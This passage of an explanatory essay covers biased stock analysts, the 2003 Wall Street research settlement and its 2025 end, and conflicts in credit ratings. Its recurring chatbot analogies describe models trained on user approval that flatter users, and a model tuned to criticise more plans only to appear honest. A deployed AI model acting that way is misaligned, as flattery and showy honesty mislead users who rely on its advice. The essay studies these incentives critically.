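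Commissions rewarded accuracy at least as much as optimism, but analysts adjusted only their optimism. Those whose optimistic forecasts had brought in more trading one year became more optimistic the next, while those whose accurate forecasts had brought in more trading didn't become more accurate. Lehmer and colleagues think this is because an analyst can raise a forecast in a few seconds but may need months of work to make it more accurate.

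The size of a reward doesn't show how strongly an adviser will respond to it, which matters for chatbot makers who train on both accuracy and user approval. Even if training rewards the two equally, it may mostly increase approval if pleasing users is easier for a model to learn than being right.

The people who reward analysts sometimes prefer pessimism. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied analysts who forecast the profits of banks that might later hire them. For these banks, an analyst's first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and the last was relatively pessimistic. A low final forecast helps managers because it is easy to beat. The analysts didn't show this pattern when they covered banks unlikely to employ them, and those who showed more bias were more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation.

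### Which investors took the advice literally

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, asked whether investors allowed for the bias. They used New York Stock Exchange trading records and attributed large trades to institutions, such as pension funds, and small trades to individuals. The method is imperfect, since an institution can split a large order into small ones, but it let them compare how the two groups reacted to the same advice.

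Analysts' ratings ran from "strong sell" to "strong buy", but only 4.5 percent were negative, according to the 2004 version of the study, which used trades from 1993 to 2002. Because negative ratings were so rare, large traders read "hold" as a warning and sold. They did nothing unusual after a "buy", and bought only after a "strong buy" from an analyst whose bank hadn't underwritten the stock. Small traders took the ratings literally. They bought after "buy", did nothing after "hold", and reacted just as enthusiastically when the analyst's bank had underwritten the stock. Investors who traded this way lost money, and lost more when they followed underwriters' analysts.

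Individuals may not have known which bank had underwritten which stock, because finding out took some effort. But they could have discounted all recommendations a little, as the large traders did, and they didn't. Nor did they pay more attention to analysts at firms that never underwrote anything, even though those analysts' independence was easy to see and their ratings were the least inflated.

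The finding weakens the case that users will learn to discount a chatbot's flattery. Stock ratings were public, and anyone who looked at a few dozen would have noticed that hardly any were "sell", whereas a chatbot user sees only the replies to her own questions. Investors also had money at stake and could check a rating against the share price a year later.

### When a company loses an analyst

Hong and Kacperczyk asked whether competition reduces this kind of bias. The obvious method is to compare companies that many analysts follow with companies that few follow. By that comparison, competition hardly matters, since having one fewer analyst is associated with at most a 2 basis point (0.02 percentage point) increase in optimism. Hong and Kacperczyk measure optimism as the forecast profit per share minus the actual profit per share, divided by the previous year's share price.

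But analysts choose what to cover, and they tend to avoid companies they have nothing good to say about. A popular company may therefore attract both more analysts and more enthusiastic ones, which would hide any benefit from competition. This selection is also an alternative explanation for analysts' optimism in general. If pessimists stay silent, published forecasts will be too high on average even if every analyst reports honestly.

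Hong and Kacperczyk used mergers between brokerages to find companies that had lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. If both brokerages had an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm usually kept only one. The researchers identified 15 such mergers between 1980 and 2005, affecting 948 stocks. They measured how forecasts for these stocks changed from the year before each merger to the year after, then subtracted the change over the same period for stocks with similar size, valuation, past returns and analyst coverage.

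The affected stocks lost about one analyst each, out of an average of 21. Optimism rose by about 15 basis points according to the paper's introduction, and by 13 for the average forecast and 16 for the median according to its detailed results. For a $50 share, 13 basis points is 6.5 cents of profit per share, while analysts' usual overestimate was about $1.40, so losing one competitor made the bias roughly a twentieth larger. The increase in the average forecast is only marginally significant, but it appeared in 12 of the 15 mergers.

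The effect depended heavily on how many analysts a company had to begin with.

| Analysts before the merger | Rise in average optimism | On a $50 share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 78 basis points | 39 cents |
| 6 to 20 | 17 basis points | 8.5 cents |
| More than 20 | 3 basis points (could be chance) | 1.5 cents |

Hong and Kacperczyk repeated the test using only analysts at other firms, in case optimism had risen just because the merged firms dismissed their more cautious analysts. Optimism still rose by 11 basis points after a competitor disappeared. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because these analysts had kept their jobs and most had presumably chosen to cover the stock long before the merger.

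#### Why a competitor makes the others more honest

Hong and Kacperczyk offer two explanations, both familiar from the theory of news outlets. The first is that a larger group of analysts is more likely to include an independent one, whose bad news forces the others to follow. Their example is Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst at a lower-tier brokerage, who argued in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its mortgage holdings. Other analysts then reported the same problems.

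The other explanation is that silencing everyone becomes more expensive, as in Besley and Prat's model. Whitney's case fits this explanation too, because speaking out made her famous enough to start her own advisory business.

Her case also shows the limits of competition. More than 20 analysts covered Citibank, but none published the bad news before she did.

Analysts' careers give some support to the first explanation. Hong and Kacperczyk found that optimism helped an analyst's chances of promotion most when few others covered the same stocks. They estimated that this advantage disappears when about 24 analysts cover the same stocks. They also tested whether bias was less rewarding when other analysts contradicted it. Contradiction reduced the effect of optimism on promotions but made no clear difference to demotions.

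Both explanations assume that investors want the truth and that somebody else wants to hide it. Hong and Kacperczyk contrast them with catering to readers' beliefs, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers. If investors had mainly wanted reassurance, the remaining analysts would have had little reason to become more optimistic when a rival left. The results therefore suggest that the payer conflict was the stronger influence on profit forecasts. They can't show what competition would do in a market where readers want the slant.

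Malmendier and Shanthikumar's 2004 paper reached the opposite conclusion about competition. They found that underwriters' analysts inflated their ratings more when more analysts covered a stock, and suggested that market forces might make the problem worse. But they were comparing popular stocks with unpopular ones, and analysts' choices about which stocks to cover can distort that comparison. For profit forecasts, the mergers are better evidence. They also suggest that competition makes buy and sell ratings less optimistic, but with less certainty. Hong and Kacperczyk found that after mergers the average rating rose by about 10 percent of the usual spread of ratings, and the median by about 20 percent. The first increase could have been due to chance, and the second is only marginally significant.

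### How well reputation disciplined analysts

Analysts had to please professional investors as well as companies. Each year *Institutional Investor* asked more than 750 money managers and institutions to rank analysts, and research directors used the results to set pay. Large investors also held "broker votes", in which they rated brokers' service and sent future trades to the firms that scored well. Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2007) call this influence on conflicted research the "moderating role of institutional investors". An institution that can recognise bad advice and take millions of dollars in commissions elsewhere should be able to discipline an analyst far better than an individual with 50 shares.

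Hong and Kubik found promotions for accurate analysts, which suggests that this discipline worked to some extent. Hong and Kacperczyk also cite Fang and Yasuda (2009), who studied reputation as a disciplinary mechanism, to support the point that careers depended on both accuracy and optimism. But the magazine's poll also rewarded analysts for written reports and overall service, and only its other two categories, stock picking and earnings estimates, tested whether they were right.

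A strong personal reputation gave an analyst more to lose, but it could also protect her from the consequences of mistakes. In Hong and Kubik's data, poor accuracy made ordinary analysts at prestigious firms more likely to move to less prestigious ones, but it had no such effect on analysts who had just made the magazine's first team. Clients may have valued these analysts for things other than accuracy, such as industry contacts.

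Professional readers may prefer forecasts with a steady bias to forecasts that are right on average. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* found that analysts who made consistent errors were less likely to be demoted and more likely to become stars. Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always 5 cents too low, while another's are unpredictably 3 cents too high or too low. The second analyst's forecasts are closer to the truth, but a fund manager who knows the first analyst's habits can add 5 cents and get the exact answer. The benefits of consistency were greater where institutional investors were more prominent. These investors had learned to correct for a steady bias, which helped them but not individuals who took the forecasts at face value.

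Reputation can also discourage an analyst from disagreeing with her peers. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts and, even after controlling for accuracy, for forecasts that departed from the consensus. An employer who doesn't yet know a young analyst's ability may take an unusual forecast as a sign of incompetence, just as readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model take surprising news as a sign of a poor source.

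### What carries over to chatbots

Trading commissions and engagement metrics are the closest match. Both are easy to count and arrive soon after the advice, long before anyone knows if it was good. Both reward an adviser for being useful as well as for being pleasing, so a company can truthfully say that its metric favours quality, but Lehmer and colleagues' results show why that isn't enough. The analysts' habit of repeating whatever had brought in trades the year before also resembles training a chatbot on user feedback, except that training can repeat the process much faster.

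Small investors are also a reasonable match for chatbot users, because they dealt with a professional adviser who knew more than they did, and they rarely made allowances for the adviser's incentives. Large investors have no obvious equivalent among people asking about their marriages or business plans. Companies that buy chatbots for thousands of employees could test them and switch suppliers, but they would probably test how well the models write code or summarise contracts, rather than their advice to someone who wants to cut off her brother.

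The main difference is that payers with a conflict of interest reward analysts for optimism, while users themselves reward chatbots for being agreeable. A new chatbot company could tell the woman with the café plan the truth without having to resist a bribe, but it might have to accept that she would enjoy the conversation less.

Analysts also publish their forecasts, so other analysts and investors can compare them. Whitney's report put pressure on other analysts because their clients could read it. If one chatbot warns a user that her savings will run out, a rival that encouraged her the day before loses credibility only if she asks both and believes the warning. Researchers could make at least some of this advice public by publishing comparisons of how different chatbots answer the same questions.

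More encouragingly, Hong and Kacperczyk found that analysts also raised their forecasts of long-term profit growth after the mergers. Relative to the usual spread of such forecasts, this increase was about twice as large as the one for annual profits. Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that competition may matter more for long-term forecasts because they are harder to verify. If so, competition can restrain an adviser even when the outcome won't be known for years. But growth forecasts are still public numbers about the same company, and investors can eventually compare them with its accounts. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice will never get a number they can check in this way.

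## The 2003 settlement on analyst research and its end in 2025

In 2003 American regulators tried to remove the payer conflict from stock research by separating analysts from their employers' investment bankers. Ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and reorganise their research departments, and two more accepted similar terms in 2004. Ratings became less optimistic, and analysts favoured their banks' clients less openly. But part of the change had started before the reforms, and it isn't clear that the advice became more useful to investors.

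### What analysts wrote in private

In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, released e-mails from the brokerage Merrill Lynch. CNN/Money (2002) reported that an analyst there had called the internet company InfoSpace a "piece of junk" in October 2000, when Merrill gave the stock its top rating. The shares fell from $21 that month to about $1.50 by the time Spitzer released the e-mails.

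The analyst was Henry Blodget, the head of Merrill's internet research. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, later sued him and compared his e-mails with his published reports. Merrill's ratings ran from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), but according to the SEC's *Complaint*, Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or 5 between 1999 and 2001. In January 2001 he began covering GoTo.com, which had recently hired Merrill's bankers. His rating was neutral for the coming year and "buy" for the longer term. He replied "nothin" when a professional investor asked what was interesting about GoTo except the banking fees.

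A company that chose another bank could expect a harsher opinion. On 25 May 2001 GoTo told Merrill that it would probably use another bank to sell its new shares. Within hours, a colleague sent Blodget a draft report downgrading the stock because its price had doubled in about a month. Merrill had called the stock attractive two days earlier, at a slightly higher price. Blodget published the downgrade on 6 June, the day GoTo announced that other banks would handle the sale.

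Another Merrill analyst emailed an unpublished report to the finance chief of Tyco, an industrial company, and promised not to release it before hearing back. The message ended "LOYAL TYCO EMPLOYEE!", according to the SEC's separate complaint against Merrill.

Out-Law News reported that Merrill said Spitzer had taken a limited number of e-mails out of context. The InfoSpace exchange slightly supports that defence. Later the same morning, a Merrill financial consultant told Blodget that InfoSpace's annual report was better than a news article had suggested, and Blodget forwarded the message to another analyst with the comment "Phew". But he still wanted to cut the price target from $100 to about $30, and Merrill kept its top rating on the stock for another seven weeks.

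Biased advice is usually hard to prove. The e-mails made it easier because regulators only had to show that analysts had told the public something different from what they told each other, not that InfoSpace was a bad investment. A chatbot has no private correspondence to compare with its answers, so investigators would have to rely on tests such as repeating a question while stating the opposite opinion.

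The case of Jack Grubman, who covered telecommunications companies at Salomon Smith Barney, shows that the approval of a firm's bankers mattered more than that of its brokers. From 1999 to 2001, the companies he covered paid Salomon more than $790 million in banking fees, and he earned over $48 million, according to the SEC's *Complaint* against him. In 2000 Salomon's bankers ranked him first among its analysts, while the brokers who dealt with individual investors ranked him last. Hundreds of these brokers wrote to complain, and one called him a "poster child for conspicuous conflicts of interest". Grubman wrote in an e-mail that he never much worried about these reviews, and mentioned the hundreds of millions of dollars he had brought in.

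In April 2001, after one telecom company went bankrupt, Grubman wanted to downgrade six others that he rated "buy". Salomon's head of investment banking told him not to, because it would anger the companies. He waited two to six months, then lowered them only to neutral.

The conflict of interest in analyst research came almost entirely from who paid for it. Advocates for the readers objected loudly, but this made no difference because the revenue didn't depend on readers' opinions.

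Professional investors also had ways to learn what analysts really thought. Some asked privately, as Blodget's correspondent did, and others worked it out for themselves. While Grubman was publicly recommending Focal Communications, he wrote that "every single smart buysider", meaning every capable professional investor, expected its stock to fall to zero. De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), in *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior*, studied 50 cases from the settlement. They found evidence that the misleading advice had moved money from individuals to institutions, according to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

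Some economists doubt that investors lost much. GAO cites one who argued that regulators never clearly connected the conflicts with investors' losses. It also cites several studies suggesting that share prices already accounted for analysts' bias. But if prices had fully accounted for it, the underwriters' picks from the early 1990s that Michaely and Womack studied shouldn't have done so badly over the following year.

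### What the banks agreed to

The ten firms settled without admitting or denying the charges. Regulators announced the final terms in April 2003, and federal judge William Pauley approved them that October, according to the SEC (2003).

The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) divides the $1,387.5 million settlement into $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in repaid gains, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Salomon paid the most, $400 million, which was about half of what it had earned in banking fees from the companies Grubman covered, though fees aren't the same as profits. Grubman paid $15 million and Blodget $4 million, and both accepted permanent bans from the industry.

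The firms also had to put research and banking in physically separate departments, each with its own managers, budget and legal staff. Bankers could no longer help decide which companies analysts covered. Analysts could not help win banking business or promote share sales to investors, and they could discuss some subjects with bankers only if a lawyer or compliance officer was present.

The rules on pay barred firms from basing an analyst's pay, directly or indirectly, on banking revenue or on what bankers thought of her. The SEC's fact sheet added that pay should depend in significant part on the quality and accuracy of her research. The rules still left a gap because, as an academic told GAO, analysts' pay could depend on the whole firm's profits, much of which might come from banking. A chatbot maker would leave a similar gap if it stopped training on thumbs-up clicks but still chose between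 versions by how many users came back.

The disclosure rules required firms to give investors both warnings and facts they could use. Firms had to warn on the first page of every report that they did business, or hoped to, with the companies they covered, and so might have a conflict of interest. Every quarter, they also had to publish each analyst's ratings, price targets and profit forecasts under the analyst's name. A firm that stopped covering a company had to explain why in a final report. This rule addressed a habit of Grubman's team, which had dropped companies rather than rate them below neutral.

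The quarterly tables were more useful to investors than the warnings because investors can check an analyst's record against share prices. Brokerages told GAO that conflict disclosures had become less useful because they were so long and complex. Groups representing investors considered the disclosures important but said they didn't show how serious a conflict was.

Finally, each firm had to offer its customers research from at least three independent companies for five years. An outside consultant acceptable to regulators made the final choice of what to buy. The law professor John Coffee doubted that this would guarantee independence, arguing in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* that a research company might avoid criticising a stock its client was selling, for fear of losing the next contract. The consultant's authority reduced that risk,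 but the banks still paid for the research, so the arrangement couldn't show whether investors valued it enough to pay for it themselves. For most of the firms, the requirement ended in July 2009.

### Rules for the rest of the industry

The settlement covered only 12 firms, but regulators adopted similar rules for nearly every American brokerage at about the same time. Two self-regulatory bodies, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), wrote most of them. NASD Rule 2711 and the revised NYSE Rule 472 were almost identical and took effect in July 2002, before the settlement. Later amendments brought both rules closer to the settlement's terms, but differences remained.

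| | Settlement | NASD and NYSE rules |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' pay | No direct or indirect link to banking revenue | No pay for specific banking deals |
| Separation | Physically separate departments and limits on conversation | Bankers may not supervise analysts or approve their reports |
| Helping to win or promote deals | Banned from the start | Sales pitches banned in 2003, promotional tours in 2005 |
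| Retaliation against analysts for negative research | Not covered | Banned in 2003 |
| Independent research | Required for five years | Not required |

The SEC added Regulation Analyst Certification, or Regulation AC, in February 2003. It requires analysts to certify that a report reflects their personal views and to disclose any pay they received for expressing them. Blodget could hardly have signed that certification for his InfoSpace reports in good faith. But the rule has no effect on an analyst who sincerely overrates her bank's client.

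### Did ratings become more honest?

Analysts did become less optimistic, but the stock market crash makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from the reforms. At one point before the crash, analysts at investment banks and brokerages issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell". By June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006) reported these figures, which GAO summarises, and found that the decline began in mid-2000, a few months after technology shares started to fall and two years before the first new rules took effect. Even an analyst under pressure finds it harder to recommend companies that are failing. Banks also have fewer share sales to compete for in a crash, so the pressure itself may weaken.

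A more informative approach is to compare analysts who faced the same crash under different conditions. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, compared the ten settlement firms with other brokerages from 1995 to 2003. Before the new rules, the two groups gave similar ratings. Afterwards, the settlement firms were twice as likely as the others to rate a stock pessimistically, and they had as many pessimistic ratings as optimistic ones.

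Madureira also looked at brokerages that had helped a company sell shares. Before the rules, their odds of rating the company's stock optimistically were 50 percent higher than those of other brokerages, other things being equal. For example, if other brokerages would have rated a stock optimistically 60 percent of the time, these brokerages would have done so about 69 percent of the time. After the rules, the difference largely disappeared.

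The crash affected both groups, so it probably doesn't explain why the settlement firms changed more. But Madureira's data end only two months after the judge approved the settlement. Most of the change therefore happened while the firms were under investigation, negotiating or waiting for approval. Bad publicity and fear of further lawsuits may have mattered as much as the separate offices did.

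Some of the change was relabelling. Before the reforms, investors treated a "hold" as bad news because analysts used it for stocks they disliked. Eight of the ten firms then introduced new rating systems, after which investors treated only explicit "sell" ratings from those firms as bad news. The new labels helped people even where analysts' opinions hadn't changed. The small investors whom Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied had taken "hold" literally, so they could learn from an honest "sell" something that professionals already knew.

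*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) used more data from after the reforms, comparing ratings from November 2000 to August 2002 with ratings from September 2002 to December 2004. Both periods came after the boom. Optimistic ratings were less common in the second, even though share prices rose during much of it, which should have encouraged optimism. Analysts whose firms had recently underwritten a company's shares were more likely than other analysts to recommend those shares before the reforms, but not after.

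These analysts were still reluctant to give clients negative ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and Kadan reported that analysts in general hesitated to be negative about companies that had sold shares, and that underwriters' analysts hesitated more. The reforms seem to have worked better against undeserved praise than against withheld criticism. Praise was easier to police because a regulator can compare a glowing report with the analyst's e-mails, but it is harder to object when she doesn't write a warning.

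Kadan and colleagues also found that ratings had become less informative overall. "Buy" ratings became more informative because analysts gave them less freely, but "hold" and "sell" ratings became less so. One likely reason is that "sell" ratings had once been rare enough to alarm investors but were now routine. Another is that firms had switched from five grades to three, and a firm that merges "strong buy" and "buy" no longer shows investors which stocks it likes best. A paper co-written by the economist René Stulz found that analysts used the five-grade system for 85 percent of recommendations before the settlement and less than 20 percent afterwards.

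So a better balance of favourable and unfavourable ratings didn't guarantee better advice. Similarly, a company could train its chatbot to criticise more business plans, and publish the figures as proof of honesty, without making it any better at recognising the bad ones.

Other studies GAO reviewed had mixed results on the quality of research. Three tested whether investors could earn more by following analysts' advice after the reforms, and only one found an improvement. Another study found that analysts overestimated profits by less after the settlement, while a different one found that investment banks' forecasts had become less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. Officials at one money manager told GAO that research was more independent but not necessarily better.

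With fewer grades available, many analysts now also single out a few stocks as "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* finds that the companies picked are more likely to be banking clients. On average, top picks are still better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations, so the label isn't simply a favour to clients. But the bad picks are more likely to reflect the analyst's or firm's own interests, and the reforms didn't change the fact that institutions can tell the good picks from the bad while individual investors can't.

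### Paying for research without banking fees

Once banks could no longer use research to win deals, they had less reason to pay for it. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, argued in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that the settlement contributed to a large decline in Wall Street research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. He did not estimate how much of the decline it caused. Banks also earn little commission from small companies whose shares seldom trade, so coverage might have shrunk even without the settlement.

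If the reforms reduced coverage, they may have caused some of the bias they were meant to prevent. Hong and Kacperczyk found that losing one analyst made the others more optimistic, and that the effect was largest at companies with five or fewer analysts. A rule that makes each analyst more independent could therefore fail to improve forecasts for a small company if it also cuts the number of analysts covering it from five to three.

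The European Union tried another remedy. From January 2018, its MiFID II rules required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading, either with their own money or from a research budget charged to clients. Until then, they had usually received research as part of a brokerage's service and paid for it through trading commissions. The new rules weakened the link between research and trading that had rewarded optimistic American analysts in Lehmer and colleagues' data.

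Coverage of European companies fell after the change, but the remaining analysts' forecasts tended to become more accurate. This is roughly what one would expect if fund managers stopped buying the weakest research once they saw its price. But fund managers can check research against reported profits, and chatbot subscribers already pay directly, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

The loss of coverage became the main argument against the European rule. The EU relaxed it for research on smaller companies in 2021. In 2024 Britain let fund managers combine the two payments again, and the EU passed a law allowing the same for research on companies of any size. According to Uyeda, American brokerages that sell research to European fund managers have had to follow many different rules, some of which conflict.

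### How the settlement ended

The settlement's terms allowed later rules to replace it, and the banks tried to end most of it early. In 2009, with the SEC's agreement, they asked the court to remove many of the restrictions that industry-wide rules already covered. In March 2010 the judge agreed to all but one of the changes. He refused to let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a lawyer or compliance officer present, because he thought such conversations would undermine the separation between them.

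In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to NASD and the NYSE's regulatory arm, replaced the older rules with Rule 2241. The banks cited this rule in 2025 when they asked the court to end the remaining restrictions. On 5 December 2025 the SEC (2025) consented, saying it believed the change was in the public interest. The court has since approved the change, according to *Time to Move On* by FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook.

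Most of the settlement's pay rules survive in FINRA Rule 2241, which bars bankers from influencing analysts' pay, supervising them or reviewing their draft reports, and bars analysts from seeking banking business. The rule also covers more than 250 firms that the settlement did not. The main loss is the strict limit on conversations between analysts and bankers. FINRA requires firms to keep barriers between research and banking, but lets them decide when a conversation needs a chaperone.

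The banks argued that the old limits had become absurd. Their examples, listed by the law firm Ropes & Gray, included bans on a banker asking an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call or listening silently while the analyst spoke to a company's managers. Uyeda added that because the restrictions came from a lawsuit, the public never had the chance to comment on them, as it would have with a FINRA rule.

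Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision in the Wall Street Journal later that month. According to Cook, Levitt considered FINRA's rules inadequate and was particularly concerned about losing the chaperones. He gave the example of an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who had improperly sought business while competing for a share offering in 2014.

Cook replied that FINRA had punished that firm under its own rules, along with several settlement firms whose analysts had done the same thing. This is a good answer to the claim that only the settlement could stop such behaviour, since it hadn't stopped the firms it covered. But FINRA's rules hadn't prevented the behaviour either, and Cook was defending a rule that his own organisation had written.

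Neither man could point to a test that isolated the effect of the chaperones. Studies of the reforms measured the whole package, including the pay rules, the published ratings and the threat of prosecution, and most of their data come from the first few years. The end of the settlement offers a better test. If the surviving settlement firms start favouring their banking clients again while other brokerages don't, the limits on conversation probably prevented some favouritism that the pay rules alone could not.

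## Credit ratings, emissions tests and factory audits

Banks that employed stock analysts earned fees from the companies those analysts covered. The conflict is more direct in credit ratings, vehicle emissions tests and factory pollution audits, because the party being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor. Someone else, such as an investor or a government trying to limit pollution, then relies on the result. These are payer conflicts, but unlike analyst research, they resemble the chatbot market in that customers who dislike a result can go elsewhere. A driver whose car fails a test can try another garage, much as a chatbot user can open a rival app.

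### Why borrowers pay for their own credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Three agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. S&P's ratings run from AAA, the safest, to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as investment grade, and the rest count as speculative, or "junk". Regulations and fund rules stop many investors from buying junk bonds or make the bonds costlier to hold.

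Investors can read ratings for free because the company selling the bond pays the agency, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Agencies used to charge investors instead. In the early 1970s, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying for them. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017), a review of the research, explains that the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad also made borrowers keener to prove they were safe.

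In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (0.0425 percent) of the value of most bonds, with a minimum of $67,500. On a $500 million bond, the fee was at most $212,500. If a better rating lowered the interest rate on that bond by 0.1 percentage points, the borrower would save $500,000 a year, more than twice the fee. An agency risks losing the next fee if it refuses the better rating. It also risks its reputation if it grants better ratings too freely, and borrowers have little reason to buy ratings that investors don't believe.

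S&P switched to issuer-pays in 1974. Moody's was already charging issuers, so comparing the two agencies' ratings helps show the effect of changing who pays. According to the review, Jiang and colleagues (2012) found that S&P's corporate bond ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and similar afterwards. S&P's ratings rose more for bonds of lower credit quality, and for large and frequent issuers, whose future fees mattered most.

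Issuers can also get better ratings without any agency relaxing its standards. In ratings shopping, an issuer consults several agencies and publishes only the ratings it likes. In 2010 the property investment firm Redwood Trust approached two agencies about a new mortgage bond. S&P expressed reservations about parts of the deal, so Redwood chose Moody's and sold more than $200 million of bonds with Moody's top rating.

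Shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's rating is independently equally likely to be one step too high or one step too low, so that it is right on average. If an issuer consults two agencies and publishes only the higher rating, that rating will be too high three times out of four, and on average it will be half a step too high. With three agencies, the average error rises to three quarters of a step. Each additional agency makes published ratings more generous, even if no agency changes its methods.

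### Did a third agency make ratings worse?

Politicians and regulators have long argued that more competition would improve ratings. Fitch's growth let Becker and Milbourn test this. Moody's and S&P had dominated the rating of American corporate bonds, but Fitch expanded, partly by buying other agencies. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In real estate, its average share rose from 17 percent in 1995–2000 to 42 percent in 2001–2006, but in one group of transport industries, including airlines and pipelines, it rose only from 12 to 15 percent.

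Becker and Milbourn tested whether Moody's and S&P became more generous in industries where Fitch had gained more market share. They allowed for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the established agencies' ratings of companies were 0.19 steps higher on average, as if one company in five had moved up a step, for example from A− to A. When they compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the effect shrank to about one company in nine and was only marginally significant. For individual bonds, the effect was about one bond in 17.

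The ratings also became less informative where Fitch had a larger share. They matched bond prices less closely and were worse at predicting which companies would default. In one test, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew than elsewhere, which suggests that defaults in those industries were not simply harder to predict.

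Shopping probably doesn't explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn think it's more likely that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. Suppose a generous rating would bring an agency $1 million in extra fees now, with a 10 percent chance that investors notice and stop trusting it. If the agency expects its future business to be worth $15 million, that risk costs it $1.5 million on average, so it does better to be strict. If a new rival cuts that value to $8 million, the risk costs only $800,000, and the agency does better to be generous. Slow feedback makes the temptation stronger, since many corporate bonds get their first rating ten or even twenty years before they mature.

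Other economists have challenged this finding, which is the opposite of what Hong and Kacperczyk found for stock analysts. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argue that something about an industry could raise both its ratings and Fitch's share. Suppose retailers became safer in ways their accounts didn't show, and safer retailers were also more likely to hire Fitch. Retailers' ratings would then rise as Fitch grew, even if Moody's and S&P were as strict as before.

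Becker and Milbourn anticipated part of this objection. They found no link between Fitch's share and an industry's profitability or demand for debt. They also used Fitch's 1995 share of each industry to predict Fitch's later growth there, because events late in the period couldn't have affected that prediction. But the industries where Fitch started small may have differed from the others in ways that affected their ratings later.

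When Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021), they also left out regulated firms. This may matter because Fitch's early shares were largest in finance and utilities, which are both heavily regulated.

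Becker and Milbourn's result is therefore too fragile to show that competition from Fitch inflated corporate ratings. The 2017 review, which Bae co-wrote, calls the question open. It also remains unclear why ratings became worse at predicting default, since a finding about how high ratings were doesn't explain a change in their accuracy. Supporters of competition had hoped that Fitch's growth would make the established agencies stricter, but neither study found that it did.

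Evidence from other markets is mixed. Vu and colleagues studied ratings of government debt in 132 countries. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller Canadian agency, gained share. A study of companies around the world found that global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power, according to HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work.

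A competitor with a different source of income may have more effect. Xia (2014) found that after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating companies that S&P already rated, S&P's ratings of those companies fell and responded more to signs of risk in market prices. Egan-Jones did not depend on issuers for income, so it could publish ratings they disliked, which investors could compare with S&P's.

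Being strict can sometimes help a newcomer attract the companies it judges. A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurers until S&P entered with a higher standard for each grade. Insurers that were better than average for their A.M. Best grade tended to get a second rating from S&P, presumably to show customers that they were stronger than others with the same grade.

### What changed after the 2008 financial crisis

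The worst ratings of the 2000s were for structured products, investments assembled from many loans, such as mortgages. In 2007 about 60 percent of these products worldwide had a AAA rating, compared with 1 percent of corporate bonds. By June 2009 S&P had downgraded 90 percent of the AAA collateralised debt obligations (one type of structured product) issued between 2005 and 2007, and 80 percent had fallen below investment grade. Bae, Driss and Roberts find strong evidence that competition inflated these ratings, although the housing crash would have led to many downgrades even if the agencies had been impartial.

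Issuers of structured products had more power over the rating agencies than issuers of corporate bonds did. A few investment banks created most of the products and could take a lot of business to another agency. They could also avoid an unwanted rating by withholding information, which is harder for a company that publishes its accounts. The conflict of interest was the same in both markets, but it probably did more damage in structured products, where a few large customers controlled both the fees and the information.

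Governments responded with tighter supervision and attempts to increase competition. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the rating agencies under which issuers had to pay upfront. An agency that charges before it gives its opinion has less to lose if the issuer dislikes the result, although the issuer may still take its next job elsewhere. In their study of factory audits, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) mention this agreement but knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

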